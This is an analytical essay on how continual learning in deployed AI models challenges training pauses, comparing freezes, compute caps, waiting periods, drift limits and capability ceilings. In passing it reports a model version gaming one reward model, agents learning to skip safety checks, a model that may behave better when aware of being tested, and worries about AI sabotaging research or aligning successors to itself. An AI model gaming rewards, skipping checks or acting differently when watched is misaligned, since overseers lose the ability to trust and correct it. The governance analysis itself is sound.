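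The amount of use fell by 2.9% in the live test of CharacterFlywheel's twelfth version, which had also begun using far more emojis. Meta could have noticed the problem earlier. A reward model trained on user traffic rated the new version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on Meta's internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The new version had learned to score well on one reward model without becoming better in general. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two reward models' win rates, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

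### Forgetting under different training methods

A model can also lose its safety training through ordinary forgetting, even when no reward penalizes refusals. How much it forgets seems to depend on the training method. Researchers have mainly compared on-policy reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a fixed set of good answers. They usually measure general abilities, so their results apply to safety training only by analogy.

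*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the amount of forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task have moved from the original model's. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in one of its two directions is

KL = Σ p_new · ln(p_new / p_old)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they separate. Suppose a model answers a new type of question with a correct short answer 20% of the time, a correct long answer 1% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Supervised fine-tuning only on correct long answers could raise their share to 100%, for a divergence of ln(1 / 0.01), or about 4.6. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer could remove the wrong answers and keep the original 20-to-1 ratio of short to long answers, for a divergence of ln(1 / 0.21), or about 1.6. Both models would then answer every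 question of this type correctly, but the second would have changed much less.

*RL's Razor* compared four training methods to test whether divergence depends on where the training answers come from or on whether the model learns from wrong ones. GRPO and a simpler reinforcement learning method used the model's own new answers, while supervised fine-tuning and SimPO used answers from a fixed dataset. Only GRPO and SimPO learned from wrong answers. On science questions, the two methods that used the model's own answers reached the same accuracy as the other two with much less divergence. This suggests that the source of the answers mattered and that learning from wrong ones did not explain the difference.

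In simple simulations, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved old kinds of answer better than supervised fine-tuning when the starting model produced several kinds, which is closer to how language models behave. Supervised fine-tuning could forget less if the starting model produced only one kind. The first result may seem surprising, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model on one successful kind of answer, while supervised fine-tuning spreads probability across all the kinds in its examples.

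Cheng and colleagues' experiments fit this result, with exceptions. Supervised fine-tuning on maths made Gemma worse at everything they tested outside maths. Qwen also got worse on many tasks, but by less, probably because a larger Qwen model had written its training examples. Reinforcement learning caused some forgetting too. On GPQA Diamond, the Qwen model trained with supervised fine-tuning scored higher than both versions trained with reinforcement learning.

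A more recent study, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026), disputes the explanation, noting that earlier comparisons changed several things at once. Its experiments trained weaker models to imitate stronger ones, and independently varied the source of the answers, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. The learning rate governed how much the models forgot, and the source of the answers was not necessarily important. Cheng and colleagues' comparison is open to the same objection, because they used a learning rate 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning.

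Imitating a stronger model is a different task from learning from rewards, so this study doesn't settle whether the same result holds for reinforcement learning. But a company that updates a deployed model with on-policy reinforcement learning shouldn't assume that its fresh data protects the model from forgetting. Much of the protection may come from the small steps, and many small steps can still add up to a large change.

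### Small changes that build up

Developers often limit how much a model can change by penalising divergence from a reference model. The choice of reference matters a great deal over a long series of updates. Han and colleagues used the model they had started with. Nie and colleagues used a moving average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints, so the reference followed the model during training. A moving reference makes each step smaller but puts no firm limit on the total change.

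The same problem affects testing. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer 1% of the time, and each update multiplies that rate by 1.02. After one update the rate is 1.02%. A test with 1,000 prompts could not detect that change, because its standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. After 100 updates, which take about three weeks on a five-hour cycle, the rate is 7.2%. A company that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one will probably never notice the rise, but it would see it clearly if it compared the latest checkpoint with the one it originally tested.

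Learning that is useful in most cases can also cause drift. In experiments with agents that adapt after deployment, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026) found that retained experience kept agents from repeating the same exploration, but could also encourage them to skip checks that the current task needed. For example, a coding agent that has found a backup in place a hundred times may stop checking for one before it deletes a database. Its users would see faster work and have no reason to complain until it deleted a database that had no backup.

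## The argument that continual learning leaves a pause nothing to stop

Updates from use can make a model better at its main work and can slowly change how it behaves, so a training pause that ignores them leaves a gap. A sceptic could go further and argue that no pause can close it. The strongest version of this argument has five premises:

1. A pause works by stopping an identifiable event, such as the start of a training run.
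2. A system that learns continually has no such event.
3. Its updates can add the capabilities that the pause aims to prevent.
4. Its developer can't halt the updates without an unacceptable loss to the service.
5. Outsiders can't see whether the developer has halted them.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that a pause has nothing to stop, and premise 3 implies that this is a serious failure. Premises 4 and 5 counter the obvious reply, which is to order developers to stop updating deployed models.

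Several authors have stated parts of the argument, mostly while discussing safety tests or regulation in general. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats a pause as a temporary halt to training beyond a set amount of computation, which is close to premise 1. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, joins premises 1 and 2. It says many proposed rules assume that a developer trains a model and then deploys it, and asks what happens if the model changes every day in response to millions of working sessions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) also supports premise 2, arguing that a model that learns during deployment has no natural boundary between versions. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy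 of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that periodic testing assumes a stable model, and that a model is never stable under open-ended updating.

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend 2025) illustrates premise 3 with a model that learns during use to carry out a cyberattack it previously could not. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative supports premise 5 by noting that companies disclose little about when they make updates. Premise 4 usually goes unstated, but the argument fails without it, because a pause has something to stop if a developer can halt updates with tolerable losses.

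### Limiting a quantity or a rate

Premise 1 describes some pauses accurately. Anthropic's November delay applied to one pre-training run the company was about to start. But a rule can also limit an activity that has no clear beginning or end. During a drought, a city can cap each household's weekly water use without deciding when one use stops and the next begins.

A training pause could similarly cap the computation used to change a model's weights each month at or near zero. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that regulatory proposals include both totals, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, and speeds, such as 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster of chips. A speed limit applies at every moment, so it doesn't require a definition of a training run.

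A speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second wouldn't affect online updating, though. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours. The five-hour update cycle in the earlier worked example averages about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a five-thousandth of the limit. To restrict updates, the limit would have to be far lower and apply to each model's training instead of the cluster's capacity.

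Inspections can also follow a calendar instead of waiting for an event. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* suggests that a government wanting safety evaluations should inspect AI companies every month or quarter, instead of at a special moment between training and deployment. Inspectors on a fixed schedule don't need to know when the last training run ended.

Limits on training computation require someone to tell training apart from serving users. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors monitoring chips first find out whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. How hard that is depends on how the developer has arranged the two activities.

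### Separating learning from serving

In Cursor's five-hour loop, users receive new weights only when the company promotes a checkpoint, which means putting it into service after testing. Promotion is an identifiable event, and if Cursor stopped promoting checkpoints, programmers could keep using the current one.

Some recommender systems already skip promotions routinely. *Trinity* (2026) describes a recommender for new users, whose behaviour is so erratic that a day's data can make the model worse. After each round of training, the system compares the new checkpoint with the deployed one. It deploys the new checkpoint only if it ranks items better overall and predicts the number of clicks about as accurately as the old one.

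*SoftModel* (2026), a research design for models that learn in service, gives each model a working state, which can learn freely, and a separate served state. A "commit" command tests the working state before any of its changes reach users, "reset" discards a session's learning, and "rollback" returns users to an earlier version.

Stopping promotion protects users from untested changes, but it doesn't stop training. A company could keep the old checkpoint in service, train another copy in private, and release months of progress on the day the pause ends. It could also use the private copy for its own research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. A pause on capabilities therefore has to stop updates to every copy, including those that no customer uses. Halting promotion would slow a loop like Cursor's, because all the user data would come from the frozen version and would become less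 on-policy with each update to the private copy. Training in simulated environments would not be slowed in this way, because the private copy could generate its own data there.

Some designs do remove the gap between learning and serving. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, describe LiveUpdate, which trains a recommender on the same machines that serve its users. Their aim is speed. Copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte embedding table from training machines to serving machines takes over 26 minutes on a common type of network, while the main processors in ByteDance's serving machines are at most about 20% busy. LiveUpdate uses this spare capacity to train two small tables, A and B, whose product corrects the original table W:

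W_served = W + AB

If W has a million rows of 64 numbers, A can have a million rows of one number and B a single row of 64. Storing A and B then takes about 1.6% as much memory as W. Changes reach users in under a second, which leaves no time to test a separate checkpoint first, so there is no checkpoint promotion for a pause to block. But an engineer could still switch off the training process and go on serving W + AB with its current numbers.

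A model that trains as it reads, like the long-context model described earlier, would be harder to freeze because it relies on weight updates to handle long documents. If a company kept those updates between conversations, it would have no separate training process to switch off. The company could still restore a tested set of weights at the start of every conversation.

Wilf-Townsend raises a harder case, in which each user's version of a model learns on that user's own computer. The developer then has no central way to turn the learning off. A pause would have to bind users, or stop developers from distributing models that learn this way.

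Frontier developers have not generally adopted such designs. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, and Goemans and colleagues still described language models as largely static in June 2026. Premise 2 is therefore mostly a prediction for frontier models. The parties to a pause could prevent it from coming true by requiring developers to keep the copy of a model that users interact with separate from any copy that learns.

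Premise 3 is true enough to matter, since the studies of reinforcement learning suggest that months of updates could make a model considerably better at the work its customers do most. Premise 5 is true of many services today because their developers disclose so little. A developer could let inspectors confirm that a model's weights have not changed.

### What a frozen model loses

Frontier companies usually freeze a model's weights when they release it, which conflicts with Premise 4. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes this as a good thing for now, because malicious users could otherwise teach a model to be racist. Hundreds of millions of people use these frozen models, so a freeze doesn't make a service unusable. The premise therefore depends on how much worse the service gets as the freeze goes on.

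A frozen model's knowledge can go out of date, newly found faults can go unfixed, and the model can become less suited to the way people use it. Researchers have measured the loss of current knowledge most thoroughly.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Models answered the questions without access to search. For most models, accuracy was higher on older facts, fell for facts from later months, and then levelled off. The table compares the month at which each model's accuracy levelled off with the month of its release.

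| Model | Release | Accuracy reaches its lower level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | June 2026 | 1 month |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | June 2026 | 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | 6 months |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | April 2025 | 10 months |

Customers already accept models whose knowledge is several months old at release. Haiku 5.5's knowledge was four months old when it came out, and Qwen3.5-397B's was ten months old. If Anthropic had frozen Haiku 5.5 for six months from its release, its knowledge would have been as old at the end of the freeze as Qwen3.5-397B's was at release.

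### Facts, skills and search

The loss of facts can be large. Li and colleagues asked models for a company's earnings per share, giving them only its name and the quarter. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 87% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to decline, but only 31% of the time for results published after the decline had ended. An older model used as a control also did worse on the later results, and subtracting its decline leaves a net loss of 47 percentage points. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had a net loss of 16 points. The net losses for Qwen3.8-27B and Haiku 5.5 were small and not statistically significant.

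The same models didn't become clearly worse at using information they were given. When Li and colleagues supplied recent accounts and company guidance and asked for a forecast of the next quarter's earnings, the models' errors didn't grow significantly faster than the control's. Relative to the control, the models did get worse at ranking American shares and funds by their next month's returns. But they may have done better in the earlier months because they had memorized how prices moved. A live service never has that advantage to lose, because its model can't have been trained on next month's prices.

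Models also seem able to reason about newer material than they were trained on. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 1,643 multi-step questions that a language model had generated from maths and physics papers published over 26 months. On average, the models scored 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their training data ended than on questions from earlier papers. Most models' scores fell after that date on fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of the same kind of papers. Remembering a paper's wording helped models fill in the blanks but apparently didn't help them answer the multi-step questions.

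Some of the apparent loss may have causes other than freezing. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models were steadily less accurate on newer clinical guidelines, with no sharp drop at the point where their training data ended. One likely reason is that people have written less about recent guidelines. If so, frequent updates would fix only part of the problem.

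Web search can replace much of the missing knowledge. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on facts that had changed since February 2026, such as the name of a company's chief executive. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23% of open questions correctly. With its own search tool, it answered 93.5% correctly, not counting questions it declined to answer.

The remaining errors often came from careless reading. In August 2026, Luna ran one search, opened none of the results, and confirmed someone as PayPal's chief executive who had been replaced five months earlier. Across the models in a controlled version of the test, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model opened no page, and 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page itself, and none when Walters and colleagues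 put the page in its prompt. A company could reduce such errors during a freeze by changing the search software.

Search does less for questions that require a model to combine several sources. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on such questions about fast-changing subjects. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%, the best result of any model tested. The two best models failed mainly because conflicting information misled them, often after they had found everything they needed. Better software might filter out some old pages, but a frozen model can't learn to weigh conflicting evidence better.

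Searching can also make answers less accurate. In *Look It Up* (2025), accuracy on questions about unchanging facts was highest when models didn't search and generally fell as they searched more. But models probably search more on hard questions, so the extra searches may not have caused all of the errors.

Supplying a frozen model with current information helps it write code, but this approach has limits. Programmers rely on libraries, packages of ready-made code whose functions change from one version to the next. *LibEvoBench* (2026) found that even the strongest models scored 7 to 10 percentage points lower on functions that had changed than on stable ones, and that including the right documentation in the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. But a coding agent looks for documentation only when it recognises that it needs to, and a frozen model may confidently use a function that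 no longer exists. The software around the agent would have to check library versions and supply the documentation automatically.

### Faults found during a freeze

If users discover a serious fault two weeks into a freeze, the developer can't fix it with more training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a frozen coding assistant that repeats a mistake its user has corrected a hundred times. The developer can still change the instructions that accompany every request, add a filter or return to an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's flattery by changing its instructions and then restoring the previous version, neither of which required new training.

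More elaborate fixes can also stay outside the weights. *PRECEPT* (2026) describes a written library of principles that helps coding agents produce more secure code. Building it took tens of thousands of trial runs, but other agents and models can use the finished library. An agent using the library also had to read more, at 250,000 to 300,000 tokens per task compared with 110,000 to 160,000 without it.

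Developers already change this outer layer far more often than they release new models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) counted 1,911 releases of just five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, before 25 August 2026. A freeze on weights would not affect these releases.

These substitutes also carry risks. *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that false information in an agent's memory can spread errors from one session to the next, and that repeated changes to memory and instructions can shift how readily a model refuses requests. Both can happen after the model has passed its safety tests and while its weights stay fixed, so a developer that relies on software changes during a freeze would need to keep testing the whole system.

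Written instructions are also a weak defence against some faults. If attackers find a reliable way to make a model ignore its instructions, adding another instruction may not help. A separate filter might, but nobody knows how many serious faults would require a change to the model's weights. However, a freeze also prevents updates from creating new faults. A frozen Composer, for example, would not have learned to make invalid tool calls or avoid difficult edits.

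### Fit to changing use

Recommender systems provide the best evidence for premise 4. Yu and colleagues used ByteDance data to show that a recommender's accuracy falls quickly without updates and recovers sharply after each one. They cite industry studies in which a 0.1% loss in accuracy cost millions in revenue.

Old weights can also do more harm than old user data. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026), a six-month-old checkpoint reduced an advertising model's gain by 3.40 points, far more than out-of-date records of users' behaviour did.

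A company funded by adverts might well call such losses unacceptable. But these systems predict clicks, so a pause aimed at dangerous capabilities in frontier models could exempt them without defeating its purpose.

For language models, the evidence concerns improvements that a freeze would prevent. Jackson and colleagues, for example, measured gains of 2% to 3% in users' reactions to Composer. If Cursor had frozen the model, programmers would have missed these gains, but Composer would have been no worse at the tasks it could already do. A freeze would also force Cursor to postpone its plans to adapt Composer to particular organisations.

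Written notes could replace some weight changes. *RADE* (2026) argues that people group very different demands under the name of continual learning, and that developers shouldn't change weights to meet all of them. A team's naming conventions, for example, fit easily into a file. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* illustrates the limit of notes with a line of students, each of whom tries the saxophone once and leaves notes for the next. However good the notes become, no student will play well at the first attempt. This is only an analogy, but it agrees with the earlier evidence that weight changes have an advantage when a skill is hard to write down.

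A company that froze its model while its rivals did not would also lose ground to them. The same essay notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from customers, a company that delayed release like that would lose four months of learning, and a competitor with a worse model could use the time to catch up. This is a strong reason for a company not to freeze its model alone, but a pause that froze every company's models would remove most of the competitive loss, and customers would still have a working service.

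For language models, then, premise 4 is false over weeks and probably false over six months or a year. But the loss from not updating a model grows with time, and Scher and colleagues propose a halt that might last for decades. No experiment shows how useful a model would be after ten years without an update. It would have to look up almost everything about the recent world, in documents that refer to tools and events it had never encountered in training. A pause of that length might need to allow occasional, tightly limited updates.

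### The claim that survives

The sceptic is still right about a pause defined as "no new training run", because that phrase is ambiguous for any model that a company updates from use. A company that updated its model every five hours through a six-week pause could truthfully say that it was continuing a run that had begun months earlier, while a critic who counted each update cycle as a run could say with equal justification that the company had started about 200 new ones.

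## Limits on a stream of updates: freezes, running totals, waiting periods and ceilings

A pause that covers continually updated models therefore has to limit something other than new training runs. The table lists five possibilities. The reference checkpoint is the one the developer tested before the limit took effect.

| Limit | Measurement | Who has to act | What the developer may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
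| Full freeze | Whether the deployed weights match the reference checkpoint | The developer stops putting new weights into service | Serve the model and change the software around it |
| Rolling total | FLOP spent on training a lineage over, say, the past 365 days | The developer keeps a count and stops at the cap | Update as often as it likes below the cap |
| Minimum interval | Time since the deployed weights last changed | The developer holds back finished checkpoints | Deploy one update per interval, however large |
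| Drift limit | Distance of the weights or outputs from the reference checkpoint | The developer measures each checkpoint and rejects any that are too far away | Train as much as it likes within that distance |
| Capability ceiling | Test scores compared with those of the reference checkpoint | The developer or outside evaluators run the tests, and the developer stops if scores rise too far | Make any update that keeps scores under the ceiling |

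### A full freeze

A freeze requires no judgement about how large a change is too large, because any difference from the reference checkpoint violates it. But if the freeze covers only the deployed weights, the company can keep updating a private copy.

Members of the AI Futures Project have suggested a rule that would close this gap. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out four tentative options for American law. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their computation for customer inference, leaving none for training.

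Auditors would need very precise accounts of computing use to enforce this against online updating. The five-hour cycle in the earlier worked example needs about as much computation as 20 Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed. For a company with 100,000 such chips, that is 0.02% of capacity. An audit with a 1% margin of error could miss 50 of these update loops.

A long freeze would probably also need an exception for urgent repairs. A company that updates its model every five hours could describe most of its updates as repairs, since each one corrects something users disliked. Returning to an earlier tested checkpoint is safer to allow, because it creates no new weights.

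### A running total for each lineage

With the figures assumed earlier, a company would reach a cap of 10²³ FLOP per lineage after 58 days. If the cap applied to a rolling 365-day period, the company would then have to wait about ten months for its oldest updates to drop out of the total.

After that, the updates could resume, and the lineage could receive another 10²³ FLOP every year, or 10²⁴ in a decade. A rolling total therefore limits how fast a company trains a lineage, but not how far the model eventually moves from the version the company tested. The company could also use a whole year's allowance in one day.

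FLOP are also a poor guide to a model's capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses which measures could support a slowdown. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's post, reports that he thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding that amount, even with no limits on its research. Yet California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP as their threshold for frontier models. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering such thresholds to 10²⁵ FLOP.

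In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user pointed out that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. If so little computation can produce a frontier model, clusters too small for inspectors to monitor may soon be able to produce dangerous ones. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models but not all, and that the largest may have used more computation.

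Better algorithms would also loosen a cap on updates. Suppose new methods halve the computation needed for a given improvement every six months. Two years into the pause, the same cap would allow 16 times as much improvement per year as at the start. A rule-maker could lower the cap on a schedule, but would have to guess how quickly algorithms will improve, and the pause itself may be slowing research.

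Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This supports limiting a company's total research computation. In their second option, Lifland and colleagues suggest that each company devote at least 70% of its computation to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors then wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really about safety, and a company that used that share to improve capabilities would be giving the results to its rivals.

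These minimums would leave 5% for everything else. For the company with 100,000 chips, that is 5,000 chips, or 250 times what the five-hour cycle needs. The rule could greatly slow research on the next generation of models while hardly affecting updates to the current one.

The definition of research could create a similar gap. Westover and Sheffield (*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, 2026) would rather count too many activities toward a cap than too few, but they treat activities that use little computation as negligible. That is reasonable for a rule about the overall pace of research, but it would also treat an update loop running on 20 chips as negligible, even though the loop directly changes a model in service.

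### A minimum interval between deployed updates

If a company may change its deployed weights only once every 30 days, it has to combine up to 144 five-hour cycles into one release. Testers then have weeks to examine a version that would otherwise have been replaced after five hours. If they find a serious fault, they have at most 12 or 13 versions a year to check for it.

A minimum interval between releases gives people time to test updates, but it doesn't limit what goes into each release. A company can keep training a private copy between releases, as it could under a freeze that covered only the deployed weights. A capable enough company could therefore still deploy a much stronger model every month.

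### Waiting periods and the meaning of "new model"

Anthropic has adopted a different kind of interval, which applies to its own research. In a passage quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the company promises that for 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei said the wait could grow over time.

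Amodei also wants a waiting period in law. According to the passage Lifland quotes, it would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. It is meant to prevent AI models from building their successors with no human intervention or understanding.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, as Lifland did. The table gives the estimated delays.

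| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days or more | About 2 months (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days (60 days) |

The delays can be longer than a single wait because the company has to wait again after each new model. But they remain short because researchers keep working with the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Häggström, who thinks the race towards superintelligence should stop altogether, says the 14-day promise is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. If superintelligence is six generations of Claude away, as he assumes, six waits would total only 84 days. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but thinks 14 days is useful, partly as practice.

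Both estimates use the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. Whether the wait would apply to a five-hour cycle depends on what counts as a new model.

If every checkpoint counts, each one becomes available for research 14 days after its training. Researchers would still get a new version every five hours, but it would always be about 67 versions behind the latest. This is close to the third option from Lifland and colleagues, who would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. That rule would also delay when AI systems become able to sabotage research or align the next model to themselves.

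But Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's proposed law would cover only those with "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose each cycle adds 0.02 points to a model's score on a capability index, and a gain of three points counts as significant. If the company compares each version with the previous one, no version will have to wait. If it instead compares each version with the last one that completed a wait, the gain will reach three points after 150 cycles, or about a month, and a new wait will begin.

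The rule also has to specify whether each update restarts the wait. If it does, a model updated every five hours will never be 14 days old. If it doesn't, researchers could end up with a model that has received 67 updates since the wait began. The wait would make more sense if it applied to one saved checkpoint, which researchers then used unchanged until a later checkpoint had completed its own wait.

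### A limit on drift from a fixed checkpoint

The slow drift described earlier can pass any rule that compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose a model refuses 98% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and the rule allows each update to change that rate by up to one percentage point. If each update lowers the rate by half a point, every update passes. After 100 updates, or about three weeks at one every five hours, the model refuses only 48% of these requests.

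If the rule instead compares every version with the original checkpoint, the second update brings the rate down to 97%, the lowest the rule allows, and the third update fails. More generally, if each version can be up to a distance d from the previous one, the model can be as far as n × d from where it started after n updates. Measuring the limit from a fixed checkpoint keeps the model within d of that checkpoint, however many updates the company makes.

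In practice, updates partly cancel each other out. If their directions were random, 100 updates of equal size would typically move a model about ten times as far as one update, because distance grows with the square root of the number of updates. But updates that respond to the same kind of user feedback probably move the model in similar directions, so the total distance could be much closer to 100 times that of one update.

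A reference checkpoint prevents this only while it stays fixed. If the company replaces it every month, the model can move up to 12 × d in a year. Monthly limits also accumulate under the fourth option from Lifland and colleagues, a maximum level of risk that independent assessors would enforce. Their example, a limit of 1% existential risk per month, would allow a total risk of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, over a year. They consider a risk limit the best option if governments could carry it out well, but warn that risk assessments are subjective and hard to do competently.

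A drift limit also needs a measure of distance. The simplest is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the old and new weights. Anyone with both checkpoints can calculate this without choosing test questions. But a larger distance doesn't always mean a larger change in behavior. Suppose a network computes w₂ × w₁ × x, and both weights start at 1. Changing them to w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5 moves them a distance of 1.12 but leaves every output the same. Changing only w₂ to 0.5 moves them just 0.5 but halves every output.

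Comparing outputs is more informative. A developer can give both checkpoints the same prompts and calculate the average KL divergence between their answers. But an average can hide a rare change. If the answers have a divergence of 5 on one prompt in 10,000 and don't change on the others, the average is 0.0005. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would have about a 90% chance of missing the change.

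KL divergence doesn't measure how dangerous a change is, either. Suppose a model's rate of writing a working exploit rises from 1% to 5%. If success and failure are the only outcomes counted, the divergence is

0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.99) ≈ 0.04

A harmless shift from giving short answers half the time to 95% of the time has a divergence of about 0.49, 12 times as large. A drift limit would therefore need separate, stricter tolerances for dangerous subjects. It would also need secret test prompts, because a company could train its model to keep its answers to known prompts while changing its other answers.

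### Retesting after accumulated changes

A company can also allow updates to continue but test the model again once enough change has accumulated. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

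The October 2024 version compared a model with the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. It required a new assessment once effective compute had increased fourfold, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

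These triggers could work for online updating because they count improvements together, so a company could not avoid a test by arguing that each update was tiny. But a model updated every five hours would receive about 438 updates in three months and 876 in six, so a harmful change could be in use for a long time before the test. Calendar time is also a crude measure of training, since a company with ten times as many chips can do far more fine-tuning in the same period.

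Both companies later changed their approach. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision replaced its figures with a looser intention to evaluate its most powerful models regularly. Anthropic's version 3.0, from February 2026, relies on risk reports every three to six months, which can come too late if a model changes quickly between reports.

Amodei's proposed legislation, as quoted by Lifland, would instead require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they started training or internally deploying a new frontier model. For a model updated on a five-hour cycle, the number of assessments would again depend on what counts as a new model. A trigger based on accumulated change would avoid that problem.

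### A ceiling on measured capability

A capability ceiling serves the purpose of a pause more directly than a limit on computation or drift does, and better algorithms don't loosen it. But it depends on a measure that detects gains from the kind of training a company is doing.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. They would pass each limit only after they got better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pre-training loss sums up broad ability in one number, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

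For the same reason, it can't detect updates made through reinforcement learning. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 have the same pre-training loss because Cursor built both from the Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, and further five-hour cycles would not change that loss. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), shows how large the gap can be. The comparison uses scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

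| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit that required loss to stay above 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts, but the losses in the table are OpenAI's figures.

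A company can also make its pre-training loss higher than it needs to be. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. The model could be very capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, because it gives the letter a probability of zero. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but subtler ones exist. Kaplan argues that capability scores are harder to manipulate, because a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. This argument is weaker for a private copy that no customer uses.

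Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pre-training could push companies towards smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, Anthropic tested four recent Claude models for misaligned behaviour. Models with larger base models had lower, better scores, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better for the test. Still, a pause on pre-training that didn't restrict updates from use would give companies the same reason to rely on reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can make a model's behaviour worse.

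Larsen and colleagues agree that post-training existing base models might be enough to produce an AI that does research as well as the best humans. They would still welcome a limit on pre-training loss, because companies could add other limits to it later. They are more worried that companies would keep discovering better algorithms during the pause and use them all at once when it ended. A ceiling on deployed models has the same weakness if the company continues its research in private.

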